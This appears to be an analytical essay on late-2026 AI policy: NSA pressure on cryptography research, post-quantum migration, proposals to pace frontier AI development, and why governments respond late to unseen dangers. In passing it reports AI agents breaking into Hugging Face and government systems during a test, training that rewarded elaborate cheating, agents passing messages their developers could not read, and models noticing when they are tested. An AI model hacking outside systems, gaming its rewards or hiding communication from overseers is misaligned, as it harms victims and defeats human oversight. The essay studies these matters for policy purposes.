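The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). According to Soghoian's account of a 6 December Reuters report, the agency had already shut down the research and proposed rules for resuming it, including security clearances for researchers and a "first look" at their findings for the NSA. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the effort to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA disputed the reports of a pause on 8 December (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI had not mentioned a pause three days earlier, but they said they had restricted access to the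 findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

In Mosca's terms, a pause is meant to lengthen *z* while everyone works on shortening *y*. That could be worthwhile if the two companies were well ahead of everyone else and the main danger was a leak, but it would not slow other laboratories. If open-weight models trail in mathematics by the four to six months that AISI estimates for hacking, a pause might provide months of extra time for a migration that takes years. The companies themselves cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

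The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging new attacks, because seeing them early would help it break foreign codes as well as protect American ones. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead, and independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk.

### A ready replacement and a slow timetable

NIST took seven years and eight months to go from its call for algorithms to finished standards. If it had waited for the December 2026 demonstration and worked at the same pace, it would have finished in August 2034, and organisations could only then have started to migrate. Because NIST had planned for a machine that still does not exist, organisations could start at once with algorithms that had been available for more than two years. This is the clearest benefit of early action in the cases so far.

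Some of that was luck. NIST chose new mathematical problems because Shor's method defeats the old ones, and the weaknesses that AI found were apparently in the old ones too. AI could as easily have found a serious flaw in lattices, and the attack on HAWK is a reminder that the new problems have been studied for less time. But the planners had also reduced the risk by inviting years of attacks on every candidate and by not relying on lattices for all their signatures. Trump's order defines post-quantum cryptography as designed to resist both quantum and classical computers, so the remedy covers more than the quantum threat that prompted it.

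The order's opening section justifies the whole transition, including its timetable, by the arrival of large-scale quantum computers and does not mention AI. A quantum computer able to break RSA would be huge and expensive, and governments could reasonably expect to see progress towards one and to know roughly who might own it. But a mathematical shortcut for breaking RSA can appear suddenly, and if it runs on ordinary hardware, anyone who learns it can use it.

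NIST confirmed the problem when it began revising its dates 37 days after publishing them. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their migration, and Soghoian reports that it also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. It is unclear whether anyone at NIST knew of the secret findings when it issued the October version. The July results were public but did not affect any algorithm in use, so they gave NIST only a weak reason to replace a schedule that industry had been planning around since Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) published the draft, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*.

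A faster schedule has risks too. Soghoian fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that careless upgrades can take down important systems. The more lasting solution is to make algorithms easy to swap, which specialists call cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) urged organisations to include it in their migration because cryptography is now developing faster than they are used to. An organisation that can change algorithms in a week does not need to know which one will fail next, or whether an AI model or a quantum computer will break it.

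The episode also supports the critics' claim that successor systems bring dangers that present measures do not cover. Glasswing and the summer's cyber rules focused on finding and patching software flaws. Such patches cannot fix a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, so a bank that had fixed every bug Mythos found would still be using the affected algorithms.

### What the planners had

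NIST's planners knew exactly what they were defending against because Shor had proved which systems a quantum computer would break and how. Cryptographers could therefore agree on the danger without seeing any harm, so in a sense the proof served as a demonstration. NIST acted long before the danger existed, but it didn't act quickly on the evidence, since its call for algorithms came 22 years after the proof.

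The threats from successor AI systems are not equally well defined. Hacking is fairly well defined because AISI can measure it and track its growth. The outcome of biological misuse is clear enough, but uplift studies disagree about how close it is. Loss of control has no counterpart to Shor's proof. Researchers have seen agents attack outsiders in tests, but nobody knows how capable a model would have to be before people could no longer stop it, and experts disagree about whether that level is near.

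The programme also had an agency with decades of experience in setting cryptographic standards that companies all over the world used. AI policy is less far behind here than it seems, because Britain and the United States already employ people who can test frontier models. But those testers have no agreed standard to test against and no power to make a developer meet one. A legislature could grant that power fairly quickly, but a good standard would take longer. NIST's contest suggests that outsiders would need to spend years trying to defeat it.

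The remedy is the hardest part of the encryption response to reproduce for other threats. Cryptographers in 2016 did not have the final algorithms, but they had promising candidates and a well-tested way of choosing among them. New encryption also does the same job as the old, so its users give up little. Similar remedies exist for biological threats and mostly need money and time. For loss of control, developers can monitor their models and restrict what the models can access, but, as AISI's directors warned, there is no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems. A government that set a deadline like NIST's for loss of control would not yet know what to require.

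## Proposals to regulate the next model before it is built

In the second half of 2026, several people who build frontier models asked for more time, a simpler request than a safety standard. Their proposals would limit how fast a company can move from one model to the next. Most would apply while a model is still in training or in use only inside the company, whereas the American review of new models takes place shortly before release.

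### Why the interval between models might shrink

The main motive for these proposals is concern about recursive self-improvement. AI models already write code and run experiments for the companies that develop them. If each model makes its developer's researchers faster, the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop a new generation, and each generation makes research 1.25 times as fast. The next five generations take 96, 77, 61, 49 and 39 days, so all six take 443 days instead of 720. American officials needed 118 days after the Mythos announcement to finish their review framework. About one generation arrives in that time at the start of the sequence, and three at the pace reached by the end. The sequence can't continue forever, because an unlimited number of generations would then fit into 600 days. Something that AI can't speed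 up much, such as the supply of chips, would slow development before that, though nobody knows how soon.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Willison (2026), they were worried about intense competition combined with faster progress from automated research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories did not yet ask anyone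 to slow down.

The signatories wanted the government's help because the companies are in what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be better off going slower, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and usually an advocate of speed, said after the incident that the industry might have to pace development so society could prepare for new capabilities.

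### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. In April, Anthropic's formal assessment had been that Mythos Preview was not dramatically speeding up the company's research. By November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for such a speedup, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This supports the critics' claim that successor systems bring new kinds of danger, although Anthropic set the threshold itself and also judged whether it had been met.

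*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that in October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

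If AI did a share *f* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, which is 1.3 times for the 23% figure and 1.9 times for the 46% figure. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers have to check the agents' work, they may hand over the tasks that agents do best, and many experiments have to wait for computing power. But the maximum speedup rises steeply as *f* approaches 100%, so a few more years of steady improvement could matter far more than the gains so far.

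Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that the company said in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

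But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The effect may have grown since October, or the index may have been too coarse to detect it. Executives also have reason to describe their products favorably, so the October measurements deserve somewhat more weight than his remark.

OpenAI reports that its models' ability to predict text began improving much faster in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). This is consistent with Amodei's account, but extra chips or a good idea from a human researcher could also have caused it. There is fairly good evidence of some acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that each generation will speed up the next enough to cause runaway progress, because that effect would take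 several generations to observe.

### What would trigger the rules, and who would decide

Amodei rejected earlier calls for a slowdown because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He thought studying the weak models of 2023 to learn how to control strong ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

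His September essay proposed outside evaluators inside every frontier company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Some agreements between companies would need government support, he noted, because they are legally difficult. (Competition law generally restricts rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.)

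On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In June he had wanted to delay harsher measures until the systems warranted them, but he now wanted the government to be able to block training as well as release. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and that states could add stricter ones.

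On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | When it takes hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | None yet | Governments, once they have the tools | Whenever they choose to use them |
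| White House Accord, September | The companies' own procedures | Companies, their auditors and boards | Voluntary |
| Amodei: risk assessments and testing | A new frontier model | Government agencies or licensed testers | From the start of training or internal use, and before release |
| Amodei: waiting period | A significantly more capable model | The law sets the length | After training, before the model helps to improve its successor |
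| Amodei: capability thresholds | Capability growing without matching safety and security | The government, under the new law | Before training or deployment |
| OpenAI: agreed limits | A score on perplexity and other measures | Developers together | Before development passes the limit |
| Radical optionality | A later decision by government | Government | Not yet |

The earlier a rule applies, the less anyone knows about the model it covers. Before training, officials can look only at the company's plans, its existing models and its forecasts. Before internal use, they can look at test results, but by then the model exists and could be stolen. Officials know the most at release, but the company may already have been using the model for months. Amodei wants a risk assessment each time a company starts training a model or starts using one internally, which avoids having to choose a single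 moment.

Tests can be dangerous, though. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, so a rule that only required testing before internal use would not have prevented the attack. The rule would also have needed to cover how the company ran the test.

Donald Trump and six AI companies had already signed a milder agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and describes the audits as both internal and external. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."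 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended.

The Accord is still broader than the June order, whose threshold was based only on hacking ability. A company that audits how it controls its own models may catch a problem like July's, and Amodei reads the Accord as encouraging the use of outside evaluators across the industry. But an auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures while the government has no say in whether the company should train its next model. The White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, which would make it much more significant.

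### How much time a waiting period would buy

The newest idea in Amodei's outline is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days because the researchers keep working with the previous model. In the earlier example, the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the old one, so researchers using the old model work at 80% of the speed they could have had. They lose 20% of 60 days, which is 12 days. In general the delay for each generation is

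*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

where *w* is the length of the wait and *s* is how many times faster the new model makes research. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would cost 30 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated the delay using a detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They found that a 60-day wait with each model would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Both delays are well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the wait, a company would have to wait nearly six months with each model to delay superintelligence by one year.

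The estimate depends on a forecasting model that nobody can yet check against a real case of AI reaching superintelligence, but the reason for the small effect is probably right. The wait would have a larger effect if generations came very close together. The formula stops applying once a new generation takes less time than the wait, because the company may then have to work with a model two or more generations old. The waiting period therefore protects better against a sudden runaway than against steady fast progress, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod.

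The proposal also needs to define "significantly more capable". Companies can improve a model in small steps without announcing a new one, as Anthropic did with the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview. If no single step counted as significant, a company could keep improving its models without ever having to wait.

### Measuring capability by how well a model predicts text

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued on 22 November that companies should compare models by a common measure, perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Pachocki thinks most of the model's intelligence comes from this stage and that later training mainly makes use of it.

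To calculate perplexity, a researcher gives the model a text of *T* tokens and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*T*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T)

and the perplexity is e^*L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

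The table uses OpenAI's figures, as overfeed.news reports them. The last column is e^(−*L*), the typical probability the model gives the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
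| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. He also expects today's main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing them. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit.

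A threshold based on perplexity would fix one problem with thresholds based on computing power. A company that trains more efficiently can build a better model, with lower perplexity, using the same number of operations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quotes a commenter who thinks it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing power seems to explain much of the recent acceleration. A developer can also measure perplexity during training, before a model has learned to act as an agent.

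However, the companies would have to agree on how to calculate log-perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its score. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with −ln *p* values that add up to 100 for each. One company splits the passage into 130 tokens and gets a log-perplexity of 0.77. The other splits it into 180 and gets 0.56. With a limit of 0.68, only the second company would have to stop. The difference between the two scores is more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, as long as every company also used the same test text.

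Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised harder objections on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI concedes in its post that letting a model reason at length before it answers does not reduce its perplexity. A model can therefore become much better at hacking or research through later training while its perplexity stays the same.

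Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but a limit would reward them for making their models look less capable. A company might, for example, exclude the kind of text found in the test from the first stage of training and teach the model the same skills later.

His remaining objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. OpenAI traced July's attacks partly to training that had sometimes rewarded elaborate cheating, so a limit meant to make AI safer could encourage the kind of training most closely connected with those attacks.

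These objections rule out perplexity as the only trigger but not as one of several, and Pachocki asked for "other measurements" too. A mixed trigger could count total training operations, as the laws already do, alongside perplexity and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A company would find it harder to stay under every limit while building a much better model, but officials would have more numbers to debate.

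Frontier developers will find it difficult to agree on pacing. In late 2026, Altman went through three pacing proposals with OpenAI's employees, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The publication doubted that every frontier developer would agree on one.

### What companies have done voluntarily

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version of its own proposals. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. This is a real change from February, when the company reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it, but 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require.

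Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models from November to at least January, to improve protection against theft and work on alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement. Constantin reports that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that some launches had been delayed. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

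These steps are costly because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". Anthropic has not said how much revenue it will lose. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported a jump. One day's share price is weak evidence about the long-term cost, which depends on whether rivals use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic.

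Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's progress, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

Some longtime advocates of a slowdown were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who is going 90 km/h and offers to slow to 50, when the only safe choice is to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Gould and Bostock's estimate of 37 days supports his view that the wait would do little, even if every company adopted it. The estimate doesn't settle whether the industry should stop altogether, which depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether other countries would stop too. Amodei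 thinks stopping is neither possible nor desirable.

Embedding evaluators in AI companies is probably the arrangement with the best chance of lasting. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

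An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May might have understood the messages its agents were leaving for one another, which OpenAI's leaders failed to understand. Evaluators could also check whether a company waited 14 days. Competitors can't see that from outside, and a promise to slow down is hard to believe without such a check. Anthropic likens its evaluators to bank examiners, who also work inside the firms they supervise. However, bank examiners represent a regulator with legal powers, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and can't make it change anything. Amodei's legislation would fix part of this weakness by making access compulsory.

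### Building the powers without using them yet

Supporters of a milder approach, called radical optionality, want governments to build institutions and gain powers and access to information now, but wait to set rules until they know more. "Optionality" here means the freedom to choose later among many responses, including doing nothing. The employee letter is similar in spirit, as is Leicht and Phillips-Robins's advice to hire more technical staff.

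In the United States, this could mean more evaluators at the Commerce Department, a requirement that companies report on models they use internally, and a power to halt a dangerous model under conditions that Congress had debated in advance. None of these measures would stop a company from training a model today. They would avoid the mistake that Amodei saw in Anthropic's early rules, where most of the compliance effort went to requirements that turned out not to matter.

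Having a law already in place would also let governments respond faster, perhaps in the two months needed to apply a law rather than the two years it takes to pass one. The Commerce Department's export controls in June are a rough example, since an old law let officials act three days after Fable 5's release. They also show what can go wrong when officials rely on a law written for another purpose.

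A government with the power to act may still not use it. Officials would need to recognise an unfamiliar danger and accept the political damage of stopping a popular product, perhaps before it had hurt anyone. Preparation also can't replace defences that take years to build. The approach is especially weak for automated research, because even two months could be too slow if new generations of models start arriving every few weeks. Its supporters could respond by setting some triggers in advance, but their position would then be close to Amodei's.

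### The case against pacing

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who had kept licensing out of Trump's June order, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The companies asking for rules can best afford to comply with them and know the most about how to set the thresholds. A joint slowdown could also work much like a cartel, protecting the leading companies' positions and sparing them some of the cost of competing.

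Amodei's exemption for companies behind the frontier partly answers the charge, since start-ups would not pay for audits. But a challenger would become subject to the rules just as it caught up. The quick support of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI for his September call doesn't settle the matter either, since one would expect it both if the danger is real and if they want protection. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed the call, but a slowdown would leave his company's chips unsold.

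Sacks's charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing if the proposals did not also restrict the companies behind them. Amodei wants officials to be able to block Anthropic's own training runs, and Anthropic has already delayed one. A law could also reduce the risk of capture, for instance by barring people with a stake in the companies from setting the thresholds. Sacks has identified a real danger in how Congress might write the rules, but that does not settle whether recursive self-improvement is dangerous.

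Competition with China is a harder problem. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not wait and kept up their pace, Gould and Bostock's 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. Amodei would combine the wait with tighter export controls on chips to preserve the lead. He also wants the United States to seek Chinese cooperation on safety, which may conflict with the export controls. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline can't confirm that a Chinese laboratory has waited 60 days.

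Other critics object to any regulation of systems that do not exist. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* describes their argument that the case for a pause depends on a series of doubtful premises, and that people learn to defend against misuse by working with real models. The second objection counts against a ban on training, but much less against the waiting period, since Anthropic's version starts only when the new model exists and lets safety researchers use it immediately. It counts more against a limit on perplexity, because Pachocki would stop at a particular level without knowing what lies beyond it.

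The power to block training could also be abused. Amodei's proposal would give officials a clearer legal basis than the Commerce Department had in June, and extend their authority to research that the public never sees. Adam Conner fears that a president might secretly favour his own party when granting access to a model, and that concern applies at least as much to decisions about who may train one. Outsiders could protest if a product were withdrawn from sale, but they might never hear of a training run that officials had refused. A law could require the government to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. The appeal would have to be quick, because several generations of models would come out during a year-long court case.

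## Why governments act on the danger they can see, and when that is right

By early December 2026 no government had taken up the powers Amodei wanted, to block a training run or to make a company wait before using a new model. A politician who did so would be acting against a danger that most voters have never seen. Political scientists and psychologists studied why that is hard long before frontier models existed, mostly in the context of earthquakes, floods and epidemics. Their explanations fit the response to Mythos fairly well, but fit less well with the replacement of encryption and the early AI laws, where governments acted years ahead of the danger.

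### Disasters and the political agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials take up some problems and ignore others. After spending four years interviewing people in and around the American government about health and transport policy, he concluded that problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely separately, and that specialists may work on a solution for years before anyone in power wants it. A new policy becomes possible when a "policy window" opens and somebody joins the three. A sudden event such as a plane crash can open a window, but the window soon closes, so officials tend to adopt whatever proposal is ready.

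That describes Washington in 2026 rather well. Mythos created an opening for new policy, and the proposals already available were about hacking. In December 2025, Logan Graham of Anthropic had asked Congress for model testing and better tools for defenders, and Trump's June order contained weaker versions of both.

Birkland's *After Disaster* studies these sudden calamities, which he calls focusing events, by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, witnesses who testified to Congress after a particular earthquake mostly discussed disaster relief. When no particular earthquake had prompted the hearing, they discussed the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a standing federal effort to limit the damage from future earthquakes. Witnesses at hurricane hearings discussed relief whether or not a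 particular hurricane had prompted the hearing. A permanent programme with its own experts apparently gives Congress something other than relief to discuss between disasters.

NIST's cryptographers ran such a programme for encryption and kept working on the quantum threat whether or not it was in the news. Loss of control over AI had no similar programme until Britain set up AISI in 2023.

The theory explains the Hugging Face incident less well. AI agents broke into a real company and several government systems, which is much closer to a calamity than a company's report about software flaws. Yet Mythos led to an executive order within two months, while the July attacks led mainly to voluntary promises and plans for further study. This may be partly because news of the attacks came out in stages between July and October, whereas political scientists usually expect officials and the public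 to learn of a focusing event at the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) refined the concept for long crises, and AI progress looks more like one of those than like an earthquake.

### Growth that people underestimate

In classic experiments published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an exponentially growing series of numbers and asked them to continue it by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

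Their answers followed a simple pattern, which *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* restates. If the true series is

*y* = e^(*bx*)

then people continue it as

*y* = α × e^(β*bx*)

where α is about 1 and β is typically below 0.2. People understand that the series is growing by a constant factor, but they use a factor that is far too small. At AISI's pre-Mythos doubling time, the time horizon of the best models would grow 34 times in two years. Someone with a β of 0.2 would expect it to grow 34^0.2 times, which is about 2.

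The way experts present the numbers affects how badly people misjudge exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, considerably reduced the error by showing people a falling series instead of a rising one. For AI, that could mean reporting how fast the cost of a given attack is falling. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment on infectious disease in which one group was told that cases were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. The correct answer was about a million cases, but the median answer was 15,000 in the group given the growth rate and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time.

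Participants did worst when asked how many cases a slower spread would prevent. Cutting daily growth from 26% to 9% would have prevented 986,330 cases, but the median answer in the growth-rate group was 8,600. If people reason about AI the same way, they will also undervalue anything that slows it down.

Knowing about the bias gives little protection. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83% of participants in one group expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but the participants still showed the bias themselves. Correcting the error does seem to change opinions about policy, though. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people whose mistake was corrected became more willing to support the restrictions.

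The bias probably affects how voters and legislators think about AI. It doesn't explain the British government's actions well, because AISI had been giving ministers doubling times, the format people handle best, and Britain still had no law. Even AISI's own staff, who calculate the curve, expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer than it did and left their agents with open internet access for too long. The bias also explains little about how officials respond to biological weapons, where they have no agreed growth curve to misread.

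### Votes for relief

Preparing for a disaster may be a bad way for politicians to win votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election.

Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.77 percentage points to the party's vote share there, and an extra vote cost about $27,000.

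Preparedness spending did greatly reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage in a single four-year election cycle. They then allowed 17% per cycle for interest and 26% for wear on things like flood barriers, so each cycle's benefit was worth 1/(1.17 × 1.26), or about 68%, of the one before. The benefits from all the later cycles add up to about $15. This is an average for the projects the government chose to fund, and the best project it turned down would probably have returned less.

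The government spent more on relief, which won more votes than preparedness. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the years before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election, even with a big new grant programme for firefighters.

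Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for the voters' behaviour, including that the benefits arrive after the president has left office. But projects that began and ended within one term won no votes either. Voters seemed to care whether the money went to individuals. They rewarded payments to farmers for lost crops, but gave no detectable reward for relief that went to a whole community, such as clearing debris.

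That detail limits how much the theory can explain about AI. It fits the cancelled vaccine projects and the proposed cut to CISA's budget, since both programmes protect everyone but pay no one directly. But the measures that followed Mythos did not pay anyone directly either, so the theory does not explain why hacking got so much more attention than biology.

Other researchers think voters are less short-sighted than this. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes work by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages, not a lack of personal experience of disasters. If they are right, politicians could win support for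 preparation by explaining its advantages. But people can tell a researcher they favour preparedness without giving anything up for it, whereas Healy and Malhotra looked at how people voted.

### Slow laws, existing agencies and company secrets

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, popularised the term "pacing problem" in a 2011 book. He argued that technology changes faster than the law because many statutes are written as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have been getting slower. His evidence is mostly cases from fields such as genetics and nanotechnology, so it is harder to test than Healy and Malhotra's.

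Marchant's theory fits the missing British law and Commerce's unfinished rules under Biden's order. It doesn't fit the export controls of June 2026, because an official who already holds a power can use it within days. The theory also explains delay better than priorities. A slow legislature should be just as slow about hacking as about pathogens, so something else must have put hacking first.

The best candidate explanation is that governments respond through the agencies they already have. When Mythos appeared, the NSA, CISA and Britain's NCSC had thousands of staff working on network security. They could write advice within days, and the White House could give the American agencies a new task without creating a new one. No government had an agency of comparable size and powers for loss of control. Biology complicates this explanation because every rich country has a health department,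 but those departments are used to dealing with laboratories, hospitals and drug companies. Washington's main step in 2026 was a DNA screening policy that governed where laboratories with federal grants buy their DNA, which is the kind of rule the government already knew how to write.

Governments may also have overlooked later dangers because only the developers knew about them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos for six weeks before the announcement. Australia did not know for almost three months why someone had entered its Medicare portal. By contrast, the companies told the American government first about the weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA was reportedly restricting the research before the public had heard of it. Biology is again an exception, because the companies had made their warnings public in 2025.

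| Case | What officials had to go on | Explanation that fits best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| British hacking tests | AISI's measurements | Existing agencies for cyber security | Why Britain founded AISI before models could hack well |
| American response to Mythos | Anthropic's report, then a reported jailbreak | A focusing event | Why the July attacks had less effect |
| Early AI laws | Warnings from experts | None fits well | Most of the case |
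| Hugging Face incident | Little until OpenAI disclosed it | Developers' private knowledge | The weak response afterwards |
| Biological weapons | Company warnings and mixed trials | Voters' indifference to preparedness | Progress on DNA screening |
| Replacing encryption | A mathematical proof | An existing agency, NIST | Why most agencies then prepared slowly |
| Pacing proposals | Companies' reports of faster research | Slow law | Trump's quick but voluntary Accord |

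### The two hard cases

NIST asked for new encryption algorithms without a disaster to prompt it or votes to gain. But the early work was cheap because outside cryptographers did much of it. The usual neglect returned when agencies had to take on the expensive work of finding and replacing the old encryption in their own systems.

Politicians can evidently respond to demonstrations of progress as well as danger. The early AI laws followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which did no great harm but convinced many politicians that AI was moving fast. Biden's executive order came eleven months later, and European legislators added most of their rules for general-purpose models to a draft that had barely mentioned them.

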